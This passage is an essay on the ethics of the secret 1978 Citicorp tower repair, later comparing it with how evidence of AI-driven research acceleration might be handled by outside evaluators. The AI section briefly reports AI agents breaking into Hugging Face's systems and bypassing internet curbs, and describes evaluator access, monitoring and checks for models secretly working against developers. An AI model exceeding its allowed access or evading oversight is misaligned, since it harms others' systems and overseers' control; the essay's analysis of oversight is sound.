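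The timing also helped. Ella could hardly have reached New York before the Saturday of Labor Day weekend, when most offices would have been empty. The plan would have been much harder to carry out on an ordinary workday.

Robertson recommended ending the evacuation plans on 13 September, although the welders had several weeks of work left. The tower was much stronger by then, but the hurricane season wasn't over. The Government of Canada records another Atlantic hurricane, Kendra, at the end of October.

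### Whether the plan could replace a warning

The plan let the bank keep the tower open without telling anyone of the danger, on the assumption that it could get people out before a dangerous wind arrived. Robertson knew that this was a reasonable hope for a hurricane but not for other storms. He told Morgenstern that he worried more about "unpredictable events" than about hurricanes. The area had seen small tornadoes, and he feared a much bigger one. Forecasts arrived four times a day, so a tornado could form and strike between them. The only protection against it was the welding already done, since even the damper needed minutes to start.

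If a hurricane approached, the planners needed to know how long the evacuation would take. There is no record that they held a drill, which would have given away the secret, so they probably had no measured time to work from. As a rough estimate, suppose 10,000 people had to leave the tower by two staircases, and one person a second came out of each. The last would reach the street after about 83 minutes, even with no delays. The police would also have had to clear the rest of the zone and get everyone far enough away.

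The evacuation of the World Trade Center after the 1993 bombing shows how little planners can know about the size of such a crowd. *Have We Learned the Evacuation Lessons?*, a commentary written nearly ten years later in the firefighters' magazine *Fire Engineering*, puts the number of people in the two towers at 40,000, while the National Fire Protection Association said that more than 100,000 had left the complex. The two figures don't cover exactly the same people, but the commentary asks how anyone can plan an evacuation without knowing how many people are inside.

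Escape routes can also confuse people who haven't practised using them. The 9/11 Commission found that two of the three stairwells in a World Trade Center tower shifted sideways through hallways with closed smoke doors. Citicorp's tenants may have learned their stairs in ordinary fire drills, but nobody had prepared people in the surrounding blocks for an order to leave.

The order would also have contradicted the public assurances that the bank and the acting building commissioner gave on 8 August. Weeks later, the police would have had to persuade the same people that the tower might fall that day. Because of the newspaper strike, which LeMessurier welcomed, they would have had to rely on radio, television and knocking on doors. A hurricane warning for the city would have made the order easier to believe, and many people would probably have obeyed a police officer without asking why. But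 others would have wanted an explanation, and giving one would have left less time to evacuate.

On the same Friday, the National Hurricane Center faced a similar timing problem further south and warned the public. It issued a hurricane watch for the Outer Banks of North Carolina while Ella was still well out to sea, because holiday crowds were heading there and only one road led off the islands. The storm stayed offshore, and hotels and other businesses lost much of their Labor Day trade.

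## Whether the public should have been warned

Defenders of the quiet repair say a warning would have frightened thousands of people without making the tower safe any sooner. Critics say those people had a right to know about the danger and decide for themselves. The case for secrecy is strongest for the first days of August 1978, while the bank was still arranging the repair. It is weaker for the weeks of welding that followed. It doesn't justify the false statements or explain why engineers heard nothing for more than 16 years after the welding ended.

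### The case for secrecy

By the time Citicorp learned of the danger, LeMessurier had a way to remove it. "You don't just cause havoc without having a solution," he said in a later speech quoted by the AIA Trust. Welding began about a week after he told the bank. People usually need a public warning most when an owner is ignoring a danger, because their complaints may force the owner to act. Citicorp agreed on the first day to act, and its tenants could not strengthen the joints themselves.

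A warning might even have slowed the work, because reporters, tenants' lawyers and worried officials would all have wanted LeMessurier's time.

The tower was also in danger on very few days. By the rough calculation given earlier, the chance of collapse in August was between 0.6 and 2.1 per cent, or an average of between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,500 a day. Nearly all of that risk fell on stormy days, and on a calm day the tower was about as safe as its neighbours. A general warning would therefore have worried people for two months to protect them on perhaps one or two days, when the group meant to evacuate them anyway.

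A public warning could itself have done harm. People might have hurt themselves rushing out, tenants might have broken their leases, and the city might have lost more employers. The AIA Trust goes further, saying the secrecy "prevented mass hysteria from causing its own safety threat", but it offers no evidence that hysteria was likely.

The AIA Trust quotes Arthur Nusbaum, the construction company's project manager, as saying that the repair began with an engineer who admitted his own mistake and proposed to fix it. If the bank and the city had ruined LeMessurier for that, Nusbaum asked, why should anybody ever talk? LeMessurier had expected lawsuits, bankruptcy and disgrace, and he believed that nobody else would have exposed him. Engineers sometimes make errors that only they can see, so the public has an interest in letting them admit those errors without being ruined.

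Nusbaum's remark is a good argument against punishing LeMessurier, but a weaker one against telling the tenants. The bank could have told them and still settled with him on generous terms, although the publicity would itself have punished him. Secrecy also kept his example from people it might have encouraged to come forward. LeMessurier later told his Harvard students that the most wonderful part of his story was that "when I did it, nothing bad happened", but an engineer hiding a mistake in 1985 would not have known about the case.

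LeMessurier defended the false statements as well as the silence. He told his MIT audience in 1995 that "white lies at this point are entirely moral", because there was no sense in spreading terror among people "who don't need to be terrorized". ENR reports that Greenburg's book gives the same justification, avoiding a panic. But a white lie normally spares someone's feelings and does them little harm, whereas these lies concerned whether an office was safe to work in. LeMessurier was right that the people who heard them had no use for the truth on a calm day, but if they had known it, they could have stayed at home when it was windy.

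The AIA Trust also raises the defence that an engineer's duty to be a faithful agent of the client might override any duty to say more. LeMessurier could hardly have relied on it, because he taught his students that an engineer should look beyond the client's interests to society as a whole.

### The case for a warning

Anyone who knew about the joints could avoid the tower in bad weather, but the bank's clerks and the staff of the law firms upstairs didn't know there was a danger. If they had known, some would have taken their holidays in August or worked somewhere else when the forecast was poor. A tenant could have moved its staff for two months, and the church under the tower's corner could have met in another building.

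People who worked in the tower were running a considerable risk if LeMessurier's figures were right. Someone who spent 45 hours a week there was inside about 27 per cent of the time. If a collapse was equally likely at any hour and would have killed everyone inside before anyone could evacuate, that person's chance of dying in August was about 1 in 600 with the damper running all month, and 1 in 180 without it. The evacuation plan would have lowered those odds if it worked, and the NIST findings suggest that the wind was less dangerous than LeMessurier thought. But the group had only his figures when it chose secrecy, and many people would refuse to take such a risk for a month of office work.

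A warning might also have sped up the repair after all, since the welders could have worked longer hours if tenants had moved out.

Misleading people was a further wrong. Tenants who are told nothing can still ask why there is plywood around a column, but the bank's tenants had already been given an answer, which the city had endorsed, so they had little reason to ask.

Secrecy also kept other engineers from learning from the mistake. In July 1981 two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. ENR's reviewer sees a resemblance to Citicorp, because a structural engineer had failed to review a changed steel shop drawing thoroughly. The AIA Trust thinks the Citicorp story would not have prevented the collapse, because the Hyatt's engineers had dismissed contractors' complaints about the walkways and didn't find the flaws in their own design process even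 after an unrelated collapse in the hotel's atrium. That is a reasonable guess about those engineers, but others might have been readier to learn and found flaws in other buildings. LeMessurier told the MIT audience about another badly under-designed tower and added that "there are a lot of them out there".

### Kremer's six criticisms

Kremer was puzzled that ethicists kept praising the case after engineers had begun to question it in print. He found praise in textbooks, a civil engineering journal and a training course for architects. He responded with criticisms under six headings, and only some of them concern what the public was told.

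| Subject | Kremer's criticism | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Wind loads | The designer of such an unusual frame should have gone beyond routine analysis | The design |
| Bolted joints | The key designers should all have taken part in the decision to replace the welds | The design |
| Professional responsibility | LeMessurier considered hiding the danger, praised colleagues who he thought would hide it, and wouldn't identify another unsafe building | Silence |
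| Public statements | The bank, LeMessurier and a city official misled the public, and nobody who knew the truth corrected them | Misleading statements only |
| Public safety | The group denied people in the evacuation zone any say in their own safety | Silence |
| Professional knowledge | LeMessurier kept the lesson from other engineers for almost two decades | Silence, mostly after the repair |

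Kremer bases his complaint about public statements on a rule in the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) that engineers should make such statements "only in an objective and truthful manner". The rule doesn't require engineers to say anything, so the complaint wouldn't have applied if everyone involved had refused to comment. LeMessurier could have kept the secret without breaking the rule, and he briefly did so when he declined to tell *Engineering News-Record* whether the work was necessary.

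Kremer's complaint about public safety would remain even if the bank had never issued a press release. He calls the group's behaviour paternalistic, meaning that it decided for other people what was good for them. This objection is also harder to answer, because good intentions don't excuse paternalism. A defender has to show that the people in the zone would have agreed not to be told, or that asking them would have endangered them.

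The complaint about professional knowledge is a separate issue, because few of the arguments for secrecy in August still applied in November. The tower was safe by then, so an article about it could not have caused a panic.

Kremer is least fair when he criticises LeMessurier for briefly thinking of suicide, which might have left the danger unreported. LeMessurier dismissed the idea almost at once, and it has little bearing on whether he was right not to warn the public.

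### Case 98-9

Kremer reports that a 1996 cover story in *Civil Engineering* helped bring the matter before NSPE's Board of Ethical Review. Stanley Goldstein, apparently the same man who had run LeMessurier's New York office, co-wrote the story. The board published its opinion as Case 98-9, *Duty To Report Unsafe Conditions/ Client Request For Secrecy*. The opinion names nobody, but the facts are clearly those of the Citicorp case.

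In the board's version, Engineer A designs a large and innovative building and finds after people have moved in that he left something out of his calculations. Severe but not unusual winds could bring the building down, perhaps along with others around it. He tells the architect and the client, who agree with Engineer B, the city engineer, on repairs that will take a few months. They set up storm monitoring and an evacuation plan. The client and the architect want the matter kept secret. Engineer B thinks the office workers may have a right to know, but the others answer that the risk of panic matters more. The board asked whether it was ethical for Engineer A to go along with the secrecy and for Engineer B to maintain it.

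The board cited six sections of NSPE's code, and they pull in different directions:

- Section I.1 makes public safety, health and welfare "paramount".
- Section II.1.a requires engineers who have been overruled on a matter of life or property to notify the client and any other appropriate authority.
- Section II.1.c forbids them to reveal a client's information without consent, unless the law or the code authorises or requires it.
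- Section II.1.e forbids them to help anyone practise engineering unlawfully.
- Section II.4 requires them to be faithful agents or trustees of their clients.
- Section III.4 forbids them to disclose confidential information about a client's business.

The board could use Section II.1.c to reconcile the other sections. If the code requires an engineer to protect the public, it also authorises the engineer to disclose a danger, and the duty of confidentiality does not prevent this. Section II.1.e is not obviously relevant to the case. The board cites it for the duty to notify an authority, but that duty appears in II.1.a, so the reference is probably a mistake or a result of later renumbering.

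The board praised Engineer A for reporting the flaw promptly and designing a repair. It accepted that avoiding panic was "a legitimate factor". But the repairs would take months, and until they were finished, only an untested evacuation plan would protect thousands of people from disaster. The board held that keeping critical information from them for so long was "not a valid alternative". It said Engineer A should have told his client that he would inform the appropriate authorities unless the client and the architect immediately made and carried out a plan to do so. The board thought such a plan, made with help from lawyers and a public relations firm, could have protected people without causing panic. It concluded that both engineers had acted unethically.

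Nobody lies in the board's version of the case, so the board condemned silence alone. That makes its opinion a stronger verdict against secrecy than it may appear. LeMessurier did more than go along with a client's wishes. He suggested the cover story and gave a magazine a false assurance, so the board would presumably have judged him more harshly than Engineer A.

The board's reasoning has weak points, though. It relied on three earlier cases in which a client or employer wasn't fixing a problem. One client was selling an apartment building with unsafe wiring and machinery, another refused to pay for a site representative on a dangerous job, and a city administrator tried to suppress news of an overloaded sewage plant. Citicorp, by contrast, was spending millions of dollars to remove the danger. An engineer who keeps quiet while the owner does nothing leaves people exposed indefinitely,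 whereas LeMessurier kept quiet about a danger that repairs were reducing every night. The board answered that a few months is still a long time, but it didn't say how short a repair would have to be for silence to be acceptable.

It is also vague about whom the engineers should have told. It concedes that the city engineer might count as an appropriate authority, but then says the size of the danger called for "higher authorities". In 1978 ten senior city officials, the police and the mayor's emergency office were involved. LeMessurier could fairly have replied that he had told the authorities and they had chosen not to tell anyone else.

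Kremer says that the winning entry in a 1999 NSPE essay contest on the same facts reached essentially the same conclusion. By contrast, an American Society of Civil Engineers ethics column written shortly after LeMessurier's death called his behaviour "praiseworthy and exemplary" (Hoke 2007). Hoke quoted the society's rule against knowingly taking part in dishonest practices, and noted that the canons she cited had hardly changed since 1976, so they applied in 1978. Her praise covers the confession and the repair, which NSPE also praised. She didn't mention the press release or the magazine interview, and gave no opinion on whether the public should have been told.

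### Would people have panicked?

LeMessurier and the AIA Trust assumed that a warning could cause panic, and NSPE treated the fear as reasonable. Sociologists who study disasters think panic is much less common than most people suppose. Clarke (2003), in *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events*, wrote that years of research had shown panic to be "quite rare at least in the United States".

That research goes back to the 1950s. In an interview that Schneier excerpts in *Elite Panic*, Rebecca Solnit counts Enrico Quarantelli among the field's major figures and says that its findings gave them "enormous confidence in human nature". Quarantelli argued in a 1954 article that people flee in panic chiefly when they think they are about to be trapped and feel that nobody can help them. If he was right, the timing of a warning matters a great deal. People told in early August that the tower might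 be unsafe in a hurricane would have had weeks to decide what to do, while people told by a police officer a few hours before a storm would have been much closer to the conditions he described. By waiting, the group made panic less likely in August but more likely on the day of an evacuation.

Officials can also misjudge the public. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) describes three ways people in power are involved in panic: they fear it in others, they cause it, and they panic themselves. Its examples include Clarke and Chess's own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive", so it can't establish what happened in New York in 1978. People there certainly did fear panic. "We were terrorized, no question about that," LeMessurier said of the insiders. Yet the insiders knew how serious the danger was and worked calmly for two months. Most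 of them were professionals with a job to do, which helps people stay calm, but they had little reason to assume that office workers would behave so much worse.

This research doesn't show that a warning would have been harmless. It is mostly about how people behave in and after disasters, and it is good evidence against the fear that crowds would trample each other on Lexington Avenue. But Citicorp had reason to fear that tenants might leave for good, that customers might lose confidence in a bank whose headquarters could collapse, and that people many blocks away might stay at home unnecessarily. These would have been real losses, but not panic in the sociologists' sense, since a tenant who moves out of a building with weak joints is making a sensible decision. The word "panic" made it easy to treat the bank's commercial losses as a danger to the public.

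### Why the successful secret makes a good story

The Citicorp repair became famous partly because it worked. Design Observer's *When Design is a Matter of Life or Death* (2006) presents it as an inspiration and recommends that designers ask themselves what LeMessurier would do. The essay praises the bankers for not dwelling on how to "spin the situation". But by LeMessurier's account, Wriston began their first meeting by saying that his job was to handle the public relations. The teaching case at the Online Ethics Center has a section titled "Accomplishing the Repair Without Causing Panic", as if panic had been the likely alternative.

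If a storm had brought the tower down on 1 September, people would have judged the same decisions very differently. Lawyers would have read the 8 August press release aloud in court and used the evacuation plan to prove that the bank knew of the danger. The secret lasted because the hurricane never made landfall, as 99% Invisible's *Structural Integrity* says.

The tower's survival is also very weak evidence that the decision was sound. On LeMessurier's figures, the tower had roughly a 98 or 99 per cent chance of getting through the repair. If the wind was never a serious threat, the chance was close to 100 per cent. Survival was therefore about equally likely whether the group was running a grave risk or hardly any. If a hundred engineers secretly repaired a hundred such towers in the same way, one or two towers would probably fall, and the rest of the engineers would have a story like LeMessurier's.

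Many quiet repairs must also have gone unrecorded. Some owners will have fixed a fault and told nobody, and others will have promised to fix it and then neglected the work. These cases usually become known only if an accident turns them into a scandal or somebody is proud of the repair. People who learn about secrecy from the stories engineers like to tell will therefore think it works more often than it does.

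### Three other buildings

A few years before the Citicorp repair, 500-pound windowpanes were falling from Boston's 60-storey John Hancock Tower into the street. Police closed the surrounding streets whenever the wind reached 45 miles per hour, and the architects announced in October 1973 that they would replace all 10,344 panes. Hardly anyone knew about a second danger. Wind-tunnel tests meant to explain the falling glass also raised doubts about the frame, and engineers concluded that certain winds could topple the whole tower. Contractors added about 1,500 tons of diagonal steel bracing for $5 million. *The Boston Globe* reported the structural danger in March 1995, less than three months before *The New Yorker* published the Citicorp story.

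The Hancock repair was also done in secret and seems to have succeeded, but the tower didn't open until 1976, so it probably had far fewer occupants to warn. The tower's window failures are a more useful comparison, because everyone knew the building was dangerous and the city lived with a public rule about high winds. Some Bostonians found the tower terrifying, and others joked about the "Plywood Palace", after the boards that replaced the missing glass.

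Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey block of flats in Surfside, Florida, shows what can happen when people hear about defects without hearing how dangerous they are. In October 2018 an engineer working for the owners' association reported "major structural damage" to the concrete slab below the pool deck, but didn't say that the building might collapse. The next month the town's building official told a residents' meeting that the building was in very good shape, according to the minutes. The owners spent the next two years arguing over a repair bill that reached about $15 million. Most of the concrete repairs hadn't begun when part of the building fell on 24 June 2021, killing 98 people. NIST's investigators have since found that parts of the pool deck were already much weaker than the building code required when the deck was built.

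The owners at Surfside had more information than Citicorp's tenants, but their building still collapsed. They had to agree among themselves and find the money, whereas Wriston could commit his bank in an afternoon. LeMessurier's estimate of how often a storm strong enough to topple the tower would occur was clear enough to act on, and nobody at Surfside had an equivalent. The comparison suggests that having a single wealthy owner and a clear estimate of the danger sped up the Citicorp repair more than secrecy did. It also shows that an official's mistaken reassurance can do harm even when the official believes it.

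England's handling of risky concrete in its schools is the nearest thing to a test of a public warning. After the Second World War, builders used a lightweight material called reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete, or RAAC, in many public buildings. Part of a primary school roof in Kent collapsed in 2018, on a weekend when nobody was underneath. Officials spent several years finding out which schools had RAAC and treated some of it as safe enough to leave in use. In the summer of 2023, panels that had seemed low risk failed. On 31 August, days before the start of term, the Department for Education told 104 schools and colleges to close any affected rooms they had not made safe. It published a list of schools the following week.

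Parents were angry, ministers had to defend themselves, and some pupils spent months in temporary classrooms. But schools moved lessons and propped up ceilings, and most pupils kept going to school in person. The warning was disruptive and badly timed, but it didn't cause a mass panic. It worked fairly well because it came with an instruction that head teachers could follow. The department could hardly have kept the problem secret, though, because the repairs involved hundreds of buildings and were bound to take years. The public process was also slow, with five years passing between the roof collapse in Kent and the closures.

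### What else the group could have done in 1978

The bank could have told the truth in general terms. It might have issued a short release saying that engineers had found some joints too weak for a severe storm, that welders were strengthening them, and that the bank would close the tower if forecasters expected such a storm. This is close to the planned notification NSPE recommended. It would have drawn reporters, and the bank would probably have lost some tenants. But it would have made an evacuation order much easier to believe, and LeMessurier wouldn't have had to lie to his own profession.

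The bank could have closed the tower in high winds with or without fully explaining why. LeMessurier had good reasons for refusing to name the wind speed that would bring the tower down, but a safety rule only needs a speed comfortably below that, like the 45 miles per hour that Boston's police used. The bank already received forecasts four times a day, so people would have left before the wind rose. It might have closed the tower on a handful of days, most of them unnecessarily. The rule would have done little about a sudden tornado, which worried Robertson most.

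Telling only the tenants would have respected the people at greatest risk. In an earlier NSPE opinion, *Failure To Report Information Affecting Public Safety* (Case 90-5), an engineer working for a landlord's lawyer found that an apartment building was an immediate danger to its tenants, and the lawyer told him to keep it confidential. The board held that he should have told the tenants and the public authorities directly. At Citicorp, the news would have leaked within a few days, because many firms had offices in the building and the newspaper strike hadn't stopped radio and television. The bank would therefore have needed a public statement ready when it told the tenants. It could also have started with its own 26 floors by sending staff to other offices for August without telling anyone outside the bank.

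If the group still thought secrecy was necessary, it could have let someone else decide how long it should last. The bank, the engineers and the insurer all had something to lose from publicity, and city officials were worried about the city's economy. A few outside engineers and a senior state official, told in confidence, could have checked the risk each week and decided when to warn the public. This would have protected people only if the outsiders were willing to overrule the bank, but it would have taken the decision away from those who had made the mistake or would have to pay for it.

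Even without any of these measures, nobody had to lie. The bank could have confirmed that it was strengthening the wind bracing and declined to say more. Reporters might have pressed harder, and the secret might have come out before the end of August, but that would have put the people in the tower at risk only indirectly.

The easiest course was to publish after the repair. By November 1978 the tower was safe and the hurricane season was nearly over. Publication might have complicated the settlement with the bank, which was a reason to wait some months. But it would also have let other engineers check their own buildings, and LeMessurier's calculations, while the wind-tunnel data was fresh and Davenport and Robertson could still answer questions about it. In August LeMessurier had assured readers of *Engineering News-Record* that the tower had more support than it needed, and he could have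 written the article for the same magazine.

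## Whether AI acceleration evidence could be handled the same way

An intermediary could not safely copy the quiet repair of 1978, because most of the conditions that made it workable don't hold for AI. The engineers knew how to strengthen a weak joint, but there is no agreed way to make very fast AI research safe. Several rival companies would have to act together, and the people exposed have nowhere to go. The danger is also less secret than the one at Citicorp, since Anthropic and OpenAI published some of their own figures in 2026. No published source appears to compare the Citicorp repair with AI acceleration evidence, so these parallels are untested.

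### What the developers measure

Tests of a finished AI model, which anyone can run, reveal little about how fast the next one is coming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data, mostly test scores, may not reflect how much research AI does. Test scores also can't show whether automation speeds up safety research as much as research that makes models more capable.

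The most direct measure so far is an index that Anthropic published on 17 September 2026. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does everything without a human. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Anthropic's model Claude worked at AL4 on 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

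According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic built the index from internal records, including workplace chat messages on Slack. Nobody can repeat the measurement without those records. Anthropic says in its post that its models did the rating.

The index measures how much of the work AI does, which is different from how much faster the work gets done. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. A standard formula shows how AI can do so much of the work and speed it up so little. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

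Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Research would go about 1.35 times as fast if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, or about 1.8 times as fast if AI made 90 per cent of the work twice as fast. These are only illustrations, because the index doesn't measure how long each task used to take. The slowest step limits how fast research can go, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that at Anthropic this step is now the human review of code.

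The formula resembles the bolt calculation at Citicorp, where a moderate error in the wind load produced a large error in the small load left for the bolts to carry. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly, the 10 per cent left to humans would limit the speed-up to ten times. If the human share fell to 5 per cent, the limit would double to twenty times. A rise of a few points near the top of an index's range could therefore mean a much larger change in speed than the same rise today.

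OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published different figures on 6 September. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in its research organisation. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. The company added that its computing power had also grown a great deal, and that overall progress would probably lag behind these numbers. People stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

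In November OpenAI released a third kind of measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the logarithm of the score, where lower is better, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI says that below 0.8 its models gained transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Progress on this measure sped up steeply in 2026, but the company attributes that mainly to long-term research and spending on computing, and only partly to automation.

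### What the figures leave open

Critics disputed the perplexity figures soon after they came out. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects the objections and points out that the score covers only the first stage of training and varies with the data and how a developer splits text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of data.

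Mowshowitz also observes that the perplexity score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although later stages of training made the models much more capable. Anyone tracking only perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

LeMessurier estimated that a storm strong enough to bring the tower down would come about once every 16 years. He may have been wrong, but his estimate made clear what would happen and how likely it was. No developer has published a comparable estimate for AI acceleration. An index of 26 per cent doesn't indicate what would go wrong at 50 per cent, or how likely that would be. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It also says the available evidence depends almost entirely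 on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

An intermediary with better data would still have to interpret them. If it was too cautious, it could ask a developer to give up months of work unnecessarily. If it was too relaxed, its private approval could reassure people who would have worried more if they had seen the data themselves.

### What outside evaluators may see

In September 2026 the heads of both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has done more to keep this promise. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have offices, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's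 own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". To judge acceleration, an intermediary would most need to know how much computing power the research used and how much each new idea improved training, which is among the information a developer has most reason to protect. METR's staff may see more of this information than the public does, but they may not be able to publish it.

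OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their assignments. Apollo is to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its type. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. Mowshowitz welcomes this but says it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. A more basic gap for acceleration evidence is that none of the four has the job of measuring how fast AI is speeding up OpenAI's research.

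They would also struggle to take on that job under the present terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that "Nobody has access to internal Slack". Anthropic used Slack messages to build its index, so an assessor at OpenAI couldn't build the same index without them. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

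### An intermediary's place among the people of 1978

An intermediary's position is closer to Davenport's or Robertson's than to LeMessurier's. Davenport held the data and Robertson checked the work, but neither had caused the flaw or could have repaired it without the owner's permission. An intermediary can measure, check and advise, but it can't change a developer's training plans.

An AI developer is roughly in LeMessurier's position, but it controls more. In 1978 different parties controlled the design, the building, the wind data and the insurance, and LeMessurier had to persuade the others before anything could happen. An AI developer designs and owns the system, keeps the records and bears any losses from delay. It can act faster than LeMessurier and the bank did because it needs nobody's agreement. It can also keep a danger to itself more easily because no outside laboratory has a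 copy of the data.

An intermediary's access therefore depends on the developer's goodwill. Reuters reports that experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. An evaluator chosen this way can still be useful. The insurer's lawyers chose Robertson, and he took a more cautious view than LeMessurier. But by the time Robertson was making demands, the bank needed a second engineer for a repair already under way, whereas a developer that disliked an evaluator's questions could let the agreement run out and continue its research as before.

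The developers' employees know more than any intermediary, and they have been less discreet than the people who knew about Citicorp. *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government in late July 2026 to pace automated AI research. The danger at Citicorp stayed secret for 17 years, but a secret shared with this many worried people would be unlikely to last that long.

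Seven conditions helped the quiet repair work in 1978: a known repair, one party able to make it, that party's willingness to pay for it, an end date, an independent checker, a public authority that knew about the danger, and some protection for the people who were unaware of it.

### A known repair

LeMessurier already had a workable repair when he went to the bank. AI developers can also repair some failures. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI strengthened its training environments and extended its monitoring. An intermediary that found another such weakness could reasonably start by telling the developer privately.

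These measures make particular accidents less likely, but they don't deal with research moving faster than people can understand it. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared the situation to driving a car without brakes, telling CNN, "All I have is a gas pedal" (Quartz, 2026).

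Pachocki has proposed something closer to a repair. According to The Free Press Journal, he wants developers to agree on limits, measured partly by perplexity, and not to cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour better. One milestone would be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Researchers have not yet invented that successor, and Pachocki doubts that safety research will speed up enough to match the fastest possible progress in training.

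The lack of a repair weakens one of the better arguments for secrecy. LeMessurier had a solution, and the tenants couldn't have helped him carry it out. If nobody has a solution, outsiders may help find one. University researchers could work on monitoring, and governments could prepare rules for a slowdown, but only if they know the need is urgent.

### One party able to make it

Citicorp owned the whole tower, so its consent was enough to repair it. But if one AI developer slows down, its rivals can continue. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes a pause by one company would only change who leads. If three developers are about equally close to a dangerous level of automation and one stops for three months, the other two still reach it when they would have anyway.

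Confidentiality makes coordination harder. An intermediary might hold data from several developers and see that all of them were speeding up dangerously. Each might be willing to slow down if it knew the others faced the same problem, but the intermediary couldn't tell any of them without disclosing the others' secrets. Davenport's laboratory didn't have this problem, because strengthening the tower didn't depend on other buildings.

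The companies may also need legal permission to agree on a pause, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. MINT Research describes a plan for a consortium under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, an American law that gives some protection to companies making voluntary agreements with the government. The consortium would coordinate pauses before automated research began to shorten the time between generations of models. Officials would have to know about the consortium, and it would be hard to organise without attracting attention.

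### A party willing to pay

Wriston promised the bank's support within hours of hearing about the joints. AI developers have also shown that they will accept some delay. *Research acceleration* reports that OpenAI shut down the service it used for training on 20 July 2026, after discovering what its agents had done, and restored it with stricter controls. For two weeks, the company also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August.

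*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced another pause in September, covering training and some other uses of its most capable models.

These pauses are the best evidence that approaching a developer privately could work. The companies gave up valuable research time even though no regulator had ordered them to, which suggests that developers don't ignore every inconvenient finding.

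But the pauses were responses to security failures, not to figures on acceleration. A breach gives a company an obvious thing to fix and a reason to fear lawsuits, while a rising acceleration index gives it neither, and the company may regard the rise as a success.

OpenAI's data also show that restricting one type of work can leave a company's overall training almost unchanged. On 7 August it tightened security around Astra, its most advanced model at the time. Over the next week, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class work in the training programmes it analysed fell by 59.2 per cent, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the processors, and that the total in use fell by only about 2 per cent. The company may have made its riskiest work safer,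 but it hardly slowed its training overall. The Citicorp repair was different in that welding one joint didn't weaken the joint next to it.

Industry leaders disagree about whether to accept a longer slowdown. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules. According to *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted government regulation and a broader slowdown. Altman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia thought companies would pace themselves. An intermediary might therefore get a different answer from each developer, and the least willing one could make the others reluctant.

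### An end date

In August 1978 the bank could expect to finish the welding within a few months. While it kept the danger secret, the repairs reduced the risk to the people inside each week.

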